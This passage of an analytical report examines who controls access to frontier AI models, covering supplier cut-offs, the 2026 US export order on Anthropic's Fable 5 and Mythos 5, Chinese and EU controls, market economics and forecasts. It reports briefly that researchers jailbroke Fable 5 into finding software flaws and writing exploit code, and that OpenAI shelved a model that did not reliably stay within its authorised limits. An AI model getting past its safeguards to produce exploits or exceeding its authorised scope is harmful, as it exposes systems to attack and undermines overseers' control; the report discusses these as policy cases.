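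Such threats can still harm other companies. Cursor had a very rich owner, several other suppliers and many users whom OpenAI wanted to keep. A small company that sends all its requests to one developer has little to bargain with, and it would have had to spend those 76 days rewriting its software whether or not the cut-off went ahead.

### Whether laboratories will keep selling their best models

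Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that laboratories might one day stop selling access to their best models and sell only products built with them. A laboratory with a long lead can sell its model at a high mark-up. If several laboratories have equally good models, competition lowers that mark-up and the profit goes to whoever has the best products. A laboratory with a narrow lead might therefore keep its newest model to itself and use it to build software that competitors, limited to older models, can't match.

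Developers have already taken small steps in this direction. Anthropic and OpenAI sell programming tools that compete with those of customers who build on their models, and xAI kept Grok 4.3 Beta off its API.

A complete switch looks unlikely for now, mainly because a narrow lead usually lasts only weeks. Few companies could build a product and win over a competitor's customers in that time, and afterwards those customers could buy an equally good model from someone else. The laboratory would have to hold back one model after another, losing customers to each competitor that kept selling. Anthropic would also give up sales just as its largest fixed payments for computing power fall due. Big Technology itself accepts that switching would probably destroy the laboratories' API revenue.

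Sam Altman has rejected the idea, saying he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands and adding, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." This public commitment has some value, but it may not bind him any more than his earlier reluctance about advertising did. The incentives are better evidence, though they would change if one laboratory pulled far ahead or if the few leading laboratories all stopped selling at about the same time.

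A laboratory may also withhold a model because it isn't safe to sell. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

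Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer is withholding a model for safety or for profit. One test is whether the developer also stops using the model itself. A model that can't be trusted to stay within its limits is dangerous inside the company too, so a developer that withheld one from customers while its own product teams used it freely would need a better explanation.

### Preparing for a cut-off

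A buyer should start by finding out how much of its work would stop if it lost one supplier. For Cursor, the figure was a comfortable 5%. A second contract helps only if the buyer's software already works with the second model, so the buyer should send that model some real requests every month and compare the results. The two suppliers should also be independent of each other. Buying Claude both from Anthropic and through Bedrock protects against a billing dispute with one seller, but not against Anthropic withdrawing the model.

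A contract usually has several notice periods, and salespeople mention the longest. The developer may give six months' notice before retiring a model, much less before a change of ownership, and none if it suspects a breach of the terms. The buyer should compare each period with the time it needs to move to another model. An insurer that takes a year to check a new model can't rely on six months' notice, and should ask for a longer period in writing or start testing the successor as soon as it comes out. It should also keep its test cases and any data it used for fine-tuning, because it will lose access to the fine-tuned model.

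An open model is the best protection against a developer retiring a model that a buyer depends on, if the licence covers the buyer's use and the buyer has either suitable hardware or a host. The open model only has to be good enough for the work that can't stop.

The fallback model's country of origin can matter too. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing out Chinese open models. The committees also proposed banning such models from federal systems and work on federal contracts. The proposed ban is only a recommendation, but a company with US government customers would be wise to test Ergo or another non-Chinese model as well, even if Kimi performs better today.

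## Checking what governments permit

A government can stop a developer from selling a model even when both the developer and its customers want the sale. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that same day, including Americans. No notice period in a customer's contract could have prevented this. Governments also used several other powers over models during 2026, most of which work differently from controls on chips.

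### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only three days earlier. The main steps that summer were:

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump creates a voluntary review of new models | Executive order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again | Permission under the same controls |
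| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | Government request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Letter to Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Government approval |

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending access for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

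The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It believed the jailbreak gave users the abilities of Mythos, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

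Anthropic said this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the report could repeat the tests. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, according to The Record.

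Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. It argued that no developer can block every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over one would stop almost all new releases. That is right if any jailbreak is enough for a recall. The government could reply that a gap in Fable's safeguards matters more than a gap in an ordinary model's, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. That reply is convincing only if the gap exposed something that only Mythos could do, and Anthropic's tests suggest it did not.

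Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion normally means controlled goods reaching people who aren't allowed to have them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that the role of an alleged link to China remained unclear.

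In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide computing power for government research. The 18-day order therefore gave the government lasting influence over Anthropic's releases.

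### Whether using a model counts as an export

No court had ruled on the order before Commerce withdrew it, and its legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited for the order. One concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

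The harder problem is that both apply only to exports. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. Export officials said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and they have treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

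Commerce could respond that distillation lets a foreign laboratory extract a model's abilities through its answers. But programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules on release inside the country exclude finished programs. Harvard Law Review finds it hard to see why distillation should be treated differently. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a single answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. But Commerce's letter named the models rather than particular answers.

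Handing over a model's weights probably counts as a release under export law. The law therefore gives a government much more control over weights than over access through an API.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Anthropic disputed the letter but obeyed it at once, so a buyer should assume the government could send another. The buyer should also find out how many of its staff an order based on nationality would exclude. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries.

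### Review before release

The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was meant to provide a more orderly process. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

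Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft allowed 90 days for review, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Most frontier leads are shorter than 90 days, so a review that long could have used up a developer's whole lead before its first sale.

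The government had until August to design this framework, but in June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests OpenAI chose the partners and told officials who they were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. The Next Web's account is probably more accurate, since Altman complained publicly about "the government picking the customers".

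CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluated the model while OpenAI's technical staff answered questions in Washington. Quartz (2026) reports that three senior officials, including Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, took part in the approval. The public got the model 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request. But two weeks earlier, Commerce had taken the best models of OpenAI's main competitor off the market, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree. Nobody yet knows what would happen to a developer that declined a review, so until one does, an assessor can infer little from the word "voluntary".

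The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. The Associated Press reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and because it covers how the companies supervise themselves, it doesn't determine who can use a model. The binding federal rule that followed in November restricts rented chips. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers' safety practices, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

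### Contracts, investment and public ownership

A government can also use its position as a customer to put pressure on a developer. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which can shut a supplier out of work for the Pentagon and defence contractors. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic sued and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, though the legal fight was continuing in July.

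Business Standard suggests that the June export order may have been partly an attempt to strong-arm Anthropic by an administration that disliked it because of this dispute. The timing makes that plausible, but the Amazon report is another possible explanation, and OpenAI also had to limit a model even though it had no such dispute. OpenAI was treated more mildly, however, because it received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own.

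Investment rules govern who may own or fund a developer. They can stop a foreign company from buying a team and its technology even if no chip or model crosses a border. But they work slowly, and they don't restrict customers who already have access.

Government ownership of American laboratories is still mostly a proposal. In July Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake. A stake would not necessarily bring control. When the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat. An assessor would need to check whether OpenAI's terms included a veto over releases or rights to use the models. Even a passive stake would give the government a financial interest in a company whose products it reviews.

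### What China has decided

The Chinese government began by controlling who can own AI companies. It blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore, and told Moonshot to get approval before taking foreign venture capital. The Manus case shows that moving a company's headquarters abroad does not necessarily free it from Beijing's control. The order to Moonshot could slow its fundraising while American rules are making it harder for the company to rent computing power.

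In June and early July, China's Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Quartz (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) reports that they also covered penalties for leaking or stealing the technology. In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Trivium China says it thinks Beijing wanted powers similar to those Washington was using over models like Mythos. The ministry was still consulting companies in late July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

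On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. China would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the controls as covering models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max meet the parameter threshold. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites a report that lists important data and model size as separate grounds for control and adds a third threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, about 30 times what DeepSeek-V3 used. The difference between the two accounts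 may be small in practice, because China defines important data very broadly.

The draft reverses the American approach of June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, but a company that deployed a controlled model on servers abroad would be exporting it. This fits normal export law better, since weights are an item that one party can transfer to another. It also affects Chinese developers more than it would American ones, because so many Chinese developers publish their weights.

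The ministry says it doesn't want to stop open releases. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the controls would not cover technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would get a licence automatically once the developer registered. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the article reliably states the official position but doesn't show how officials will apply the rules.

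Only the registration requirement is known to be in force. It took effect on the day of the announcement, while the public could comment on the rest until 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the system didn't prevent that very large release. But once every developer has to register, the ministry can stop a release by withholding the automatic licence. Anyone who depends on Chinese open models should check whether the final rules keep that licence and whether officials can suspend it.

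### What the European Union can restrict

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue, and about $1.6 billion in 2027 if its 2026 revenue reached the $53.5 billion calculated earlier.

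The Commission can begin with a formal dialogue and make a developer's promises binding, so a ban would normally come late in the process. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have announced any restriction or recall under these powers.

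The Commission can bar a model from the EU market, but it can't take a model away from users elsewhere, as the United States did in June, or make a developer sell in Europe. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming uncertainty about European rules. The threat of exclusion works best on developers that already have many European customers, and it does little to help European buyers get a model that isn't offered there.

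### Countries without a frontier developer

Being an American ally did not protect a country's access to models in June. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost the model along with everyone else. When Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos 5, it started with American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners after the controls ended.

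A country in this position can buy access, host open models or pay for a model of its own. Buying access gives it the strongest models at the lowest initial cost. The government of Alberta, a Canadian province, has used Claude since 2025 to find and fix flaws in its computer systems. It uses the Opus and Sonnet models, which the June order did not cover. A government that moved the same work to Fable 5 on launch day would have had to move it back within the week. Keeping the software compatible with an older model is an easy precaution, though it wouldn't help if an order covered everything the developer sold.

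Hosting an open model protects a country if a foreign supplier cuts off access. In January 2025 India's technology minister announced plans to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would also keep users' data in the country. China cannot delete the copies India already has, but Shivam points out that the October proposal makes future releases less certain for Indian companies that build on Chinese models. India would also still need foreign chips to run the models, so hosting reduces its dependence on the developer more than on the US government.

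Switzerland has paid for a national model, Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's but only about an eightieth of Grok 4's. Switzerland now has weights that no foreign government can withdraw, training data that outsiders can inspect and a team that has trained a large model. Apertus is not a frontier model, though, and it will fall further behind unless the country keeps paying for successors.

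For most countries, buying access for everyday work and hosting an open model for services that can't stop would give more security per dollar than building a national model. The case for a national model is stronger where a government needs to know exactly what data a model was trained on, or where commercial models handle the national language badly. A country that wants skilled people could also train some of them by having them adapt open models, at much lower cost.

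### Whether the controls serve security or commercial advantage

Governments say they restrict models for security. The Chinese ministry, for example, says AI that writes malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure and defence systems. Business Standard notes that most trade restrictions justified this way in the past were meant to protect domestic industry. But it says China's change of direction may reflect genuine security concerns, because cheap models had been extending the country's economic influence.

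The rest of the Chinese list weakens that argument. The same proposal covers 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones, and Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that China was targeting industries where it has a growing edge. ChinaTalk says China has recently used the list to record technologies that give it leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing. Leaving APIs out of the controls also protects the part of the business that earns money directly. That choice has a security reason too, since a company can monitor API customers but not people who have downloaded the weights. The proposal probably serves both commercial and security purposes.

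Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the American order, which took a leading American product away from paying customers at home and abroad and gave foreign competitors an opening. In *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, the writer Alberto suspected that the government might be exaggerating its fears to gain a monopoly over the best models, and expected the public to lose normal access to future ones. Events have not supported that prediction, since Fable 5 was back within a week of his article and GPT-5.6 was on general sale within two weeks. He also complained, fairly, that the process was opaque and improvised, and Anthropic and OpenAI made similar criticisms.

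### Whether controls can work once open models catch up

The June order kept defenders from using Fable 5 for 18 days. If Anthropic's tests were right, it did not limit attackers, because they could have found the same flaws with Kimi K2.7, which no American order could take away from them. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow. If officials had applied that criterion in June, they might have asked for a better filter without recalling the model.

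The argument is weaker for the full abilities of Mythos 5, because Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models in that summer's joint British and American cyber tests. Limiting access to the strongest cyber models can therefore still give defenders some months to fix their software.

The American government has little direct power to lengthen that period, because it can't license or recall Chinese weights. It has threatened Moonshot with investigations and sanctions over claims that the company distilled American models to build Kimi K3. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Sanctions could make it harder for Moonshot to do business with American companies, but existing copies of its model would keep working.

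Beijing could refuse licences for the strongest open releases. American controls on closed models would then stay effective for longer, because attackers elsewhere would have fewer substitutes, but Chinese developers would lose the foreign users they have worked to attract. As long as China licenses open releases automatically, a government that restricts a closed model should test the best open models every few months and lift the restriction on any ability the open models have matched.

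## Combining the drivers into a forecast

Chips, experiments and researchers all cost money, so a forecast of who will control frontier AI can start with how many developers the market can pay for. A forecaster then has to adjust that estimate for open models, government decisions and the ways the drivers affect each other.

### How many developers customers can pay for

A developer that lives on its sales has to pay for development out of what remains after serving its customers. For the market as a whole:

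- number of firms ≈ revenue × gross margin ÷ development spending each firm needs.

In a hypothetical market, customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier models, the gross margin is 50%, and each developer needs $30 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The $100 billion of gross profit divided by $30 billion is 3.3, so the market can support about three developers. If a fourth joined, at least one of the four would lose money.

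The margin depends on the number of firms, because more sellers usually means lower prices. In one textbook model of competition, N firms of equal size earn a gross margin of 1 ÷ N. Three firms would have a margin of 33%, or $67 billion between them, which would not cover the $90 billion they need, so only two could survive. Doubling the number of firms to four would reduce the margin to 25% and raise the total they need to $120 billion, so the market would have to grow to $480 billion, 2.4 times its size in the example.

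Real figures give an even smaller number of companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion and combined costs of about $41 billion. If their gross margin was 60%, they had $16 billion of gross profit to cover $30 billion of other spending, or about $15 billion each. Their customers were therefore paying for roughly one such company. Assuming a margin of 50% or 70% barely changes the result. The calculation is rough because OpenAI's figures come from press reports and some of the spending went on marketing and administration.

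More developers can stay at the frontier than revenue from AI customers could support, as long as other funding covers the difference. Investors provide it for OpenAI because they expect sales to grow, and advertising pays for much of what Google and Meta spend. A forecaster should therefore ask how long each source of funding will last.

### Why a larger market may not admit more developers

If the market in the example doubled to $400 billion and each developer still needed to spend $30 billion to compete, there would be room for six. If that spending also doubled, to $60 billion, there would still be room for only three.

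In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why spending might grow with the market. A sunk cost is money a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000) explains that Sutton distinguished two kinds. Exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of a basic factory, don't depend on the market's size. Endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising and research, are those a firm chooses to take on to attract more customers. A better product earns more in a larger market, so it pays to spend more on improving it, and competitors have to do the same or lose customers.

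George Symeonidis, of the University of Essex, tested the theory on British manufacturing. In industries with mainly exogenous costs, larger markets were less concentrated, but this relationship did not hold where firms spent heavily on advertising or research. He also found that tougher price competition made both kinds of industry more concentrated.

Training a frontier model looks like an endogenous cost, since developers choose how much to spend and have been raising that amount about 3.5-fold a year. In Sutton's theory, such costs keep the number of firms small only if customers will pay for a better model. An insurer whose claims tool already works well has little reason to pay more. The theory therefore suggests a small group of developers competing for the hardest tasks, with room for many more firms to supply models for everything else.

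### The economists' case and the evidence against it

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made an early case that the market would become concentrated. They thought the cost of matching the models of that time was high but "not high enough to deter entry for long". They were concerned instead about the cost of future models.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* that as costs rise, the number of firms a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast". They thought this helped explain why start-ups such as Inflection and Character.AI had let larger companies hire their teams. But the market was growing too, and they couldn't tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

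In search engines and social networks, years of fierce competition ended with one or two dominant companies. Some of the same forces apply to AI. One model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so its developer can spread the cost over many uses, and customers tend to stay with a product they know. Other forces are weaker in AI. A social network improves when other people join, but ChatGPT users gain little directly from each other. Data from users helps a developer improve its model, but a company that is behind can still catch up if each extra batch of data improves the model less than the last.

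Korinek and Vipra added that a laboratory with a better model can use it to develop the next one faster, an advantage particular to AI. Anthropic told investors much the same in 2026. If this advantage were already strong, the leader should be pulling away, but the median lead still lasts only about seven weeks.

The record since 2023 is evidence against a rapid move to monopoly. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, when Vipra and Korinek circulated their first draft. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. xAI reached third place on that ranking within 17 months of its founding. Commercial leadership has changed too. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 70% higher than OpenAI's.

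New entrants are limited evidence that the frontier is open to newcomers, because few of them have kept up with the leaders. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Moonshot as frontier laboratories formed between 2021 and 2023. All six built a capable model, but only Anthropic and Moonshot were within ten points of the top in Epoch's table of June 2026. The paper's newest entrant, Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, raised €890 million and is working on a different kind of AI.

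*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open models will drive prices down to the cost of serving while developers' fixed costs stay enormous. Anthropic's rising margin contradicts this so far. Even if the paper is right about prices, more companies would not necessarily control the frontier. At a gross margin of 20%, the $200 billion market in the example could support only one developer. Lower prices would be good for users but could leave fewer companies able to afford to build the next model.

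### How the British government built its scenarios

A calculation like this says nothing about war, regulation or a scientific surprise. The Government Office for Science deals with these by writing several different stories about 2030, most recently in June 2026. It designed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts:

1. They chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. The 2026 update has six: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.
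2. They drew an axis for each uncertainty, running between two extreme but plausible outcomes.
3. Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that did not make sense, which left 13.
4. The experts voted for the five most varied and informative combinations, and the team turned these into full scenarios.

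The 2026 update scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. On distribution and model access, a score of 1 means a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, open models are far behind and most people can't use the best systems. A score of 5 means many companies compete, open models are about as good as closed ones and everyone can afford the best systems.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Who leads in 2030 | Open models | What most people can use |
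|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | The US, narrowly | Closer to the frontier | Affordable AI, as developers compete on price |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Many American, European and Chinese companies | Much closer to the frontier | Affordable AI, mostly Chinese outside the US and Europe |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Several American companies | Somewhat closer to the frontier | Most models, though scarce compute limits the strongest |
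| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two American companies | About 18 months behind | Affordable AI for most tasks, but not for heavy research |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | A partnership of the US government and leading companies | Further behind, with no new releases from notable developers | Affordable models about six months behind the best |

(An annex gives Slow Burn 2 for access, not 3.)

The office expects the frontier to stay highly concentrated while capability behind it becomes widely available. It bases this on its research and its experts' judgement, since it gives no probabilities for its scenarios and many companies share the frontier in one of them. The expectation seems right and agrees with the calculation above. But the office cites Epoch's 2025 estimate that open models are three months behind, and most later measurements of the gap are longer.

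A single score for distribution and access also hides differences that matter to a buyer. Transformation Economy gets the lowest score because only two companies are at the frontier, even though AI is cheap for most uses. Anyone using the scenarios should judge the number of developers, the open-model lag and the price separately.

None of the five scenarios combines the most capable models with wide access to them. The 2023 set included one, in which powerful open models spread quickly, but the update merged it into Take-Off, where the leading developers stop releasing weights. The missing combination is a serious gap for anyone planning against misuse, because open models stayed within months of the frontier during the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

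The scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test their own policies against them. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three for its own planning: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that AI would become highly capable, so it left out the two in which progress slows. Both include a market fall in 2028, and in Slow Burn many start-ups collapse. A hospital that buys its software from a start-up should test its plans against Slow Burn as well.

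### How the drivers affect each other

Slower progress usually helps open models catch up. When the leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, an open model six months behind trails by about seven points. If the leader slowed to seven points a year and the open developer kept gaining 14, the open model would catch up in about a year. It would probably take longer, because open developers learn partly from the leader's models. The effect also depends on why progress slows. If better methods stopped working at large scale, only the leaders would slow down, but a war that cut off the supply of chips would slow everyone.

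More expensive training favours companies that own cloud platforms. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that these companies can reserve scarce chips for themselves, spread costs over many services and add their own models to software that customers already use. Anthropic has limited cloud providers' power over it by buying from several of them, but a smaller developer may not be able to do the same.

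*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* projects that by 2030 the cost of matching the previous frontier will fall towards $5 million, while a new frontier training run will cost 3,600 to 7,600 times as much. The $5 million figure assumes that the developer starts from an open model and can use distillation, so the projection fails if companies stop publishing weights or defences against copying work well.

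More dangerous models face tighter rules on permission, which affects developers' finances. In the earlier example, a model costs $5 billion to develop and brings in $1.5 billion a month. At a 66% margin, it earns $5.9 billion in the six months before an open model matches it. If a government delayed the launch by three months while open developers kept working, the model would earn only $3 billion before the open model caught up, well short of its cost. Many customers would keep paying after that, but long delays would still make it harder for a developer without a rich owner to survive.

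Restrictions on open models have the opposite effect. If China stopped openly licensing its strongest models, American developers would have longer to earn back their costs. The extra revenue could help pay for their next models, even if China meant the policy to protect its own technology.

Because the drivers are linked, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance of losing its closed model next year and a 20% chance of having no adequate open model to replace it. If the two risks were independent, the chance of having neither model would be 2%. But one alarming cyber attack could lead governments to restrict both. If losing the closed model raised the second risk to 50%, the chance of having neither would be 5%. These numbers are invented, but for any pair of drivers, the company should estimate the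 second risk assuming the first has already happened.

### What the forecast means for three actors

The most likely outcome up to the end of 2028 is that two to five companies, most of them American, will have models within about four months of the best. Revenue from customers doesn't yet cover the costs of that many companies, but investors and profitable parent companies can probably fund them for another two years. Open models will probably remain four to nine months behind the best. Most organisations will be able to buy or download strong general-purpose AI, while developers and governments restrict the most dangerous abilities.

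The table applies the three questions from the first section to three very different actors.

| | Leading laboratory that rents its chips | Developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute | Company in a country without a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it build a frontier model? | Yes, while it can pay for and renew its leases | No, but it may match today's frontier in about two years, or improve an open model for a narrow purpose sooner | No |
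| Can it run a strong model without permission? | It has the weights but needs someone else's machines | Yes, its own model or an open one, if it has the chips | Only an open model, on its own hardware |
| Who can cut it off? | Data-centre owners, chip suppliers and its own government | Chip suppliers, and the developers whose open models it builds on | For closed models, the developer, the cloud company or a foreign government; for open ones, the host, if it uses one |

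The laboratory has the most control over frontier AI and the most to lose if its money runs out. The smaller developer can do well if its customers don't need the newest model, but it depends on other companies continuing to publish weights.

The third company can't do much about any of this alone, but its government could build computing capacity at home to run open models for the country's most important services. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. The paper warns that such national capability is useful but still behind the systems that adversaries may have, so the country would also need access to closed models for cyber defence.

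### Signs that should change the forecast

A forecaster should decide in advance which results would count as surprising. The thresholds below are judgements, and someone who cares about one risk in particular may want to set them lower.

| Sign | Latest value | Value that should change the forecast | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies within five points of the top of Epoch's index | 2 (June 2026) | 1 for six months; or 6 or more | Monopoly; or a more open frontier |
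| Time one company leads the index | Median of about seven weeks | Six months | The leader is pulling away |
| Open-model lag on Epoch's stricter test | 6 months (January to May 2026) | More than 12 months; or less than 2 | Closed models gain power; or lose it |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of operating compute | About 18% (end of 2025) | More than 30% at the end of 2026 | Faster concentration |
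| Revenue Anthropic keeps after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | 66% (first half of 2026) | Less than 55% | Fewer developers can pay their own way |
| American review of new models | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Compulsory approval, or a suspension longer than 90 days | Governments decide who gets access |
| Chinese licences for open releases | Automatic after registration, under the draft rules | Refusal for a leading model | A longer lag and fewer open models |
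| Frontier training on Chinese chips | No clear example yet | A model within six months of the best | American chip controls matter less |

Some of these thresholds come from earlier calculations. At a margin of about 55%, the example model earns back its $5 billion in six months. At a lower margin, an open model would match it before it had paid for itself. If the two laboratories' share of compute grew by a third, it would reach about 24% at the end of 2026, so reaching 30% would mean clearly faster growth than expected. A six-month lead would be the longest since GPT-4's.

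Demand is also worth watching. *Memory Scarcity* calculates that new data centres will stay solvent only if the number of tokens customers use doubles every year for four years and closed models keep their high prices. A year of much slower growth would be an early warning of a market fall like the one in Slow Burn.

One surprising value is rarely enough reason to abandon a forecast. Epoch's scores change when it refits its index, and a single strong release can shorten the open-model lag at once. Waiting for a second reading, or for a different indicator that supports the same change, is safer. Legal changes are an exception, because a government can cut off access on the day it acts.

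### Three common errors

A forecast needs to account for both who owns the chips and who uses them. A forecaster who looked only at owners would have missed OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips. Looking only at users would overlook the companies that rent out the chips and could stop doing so.

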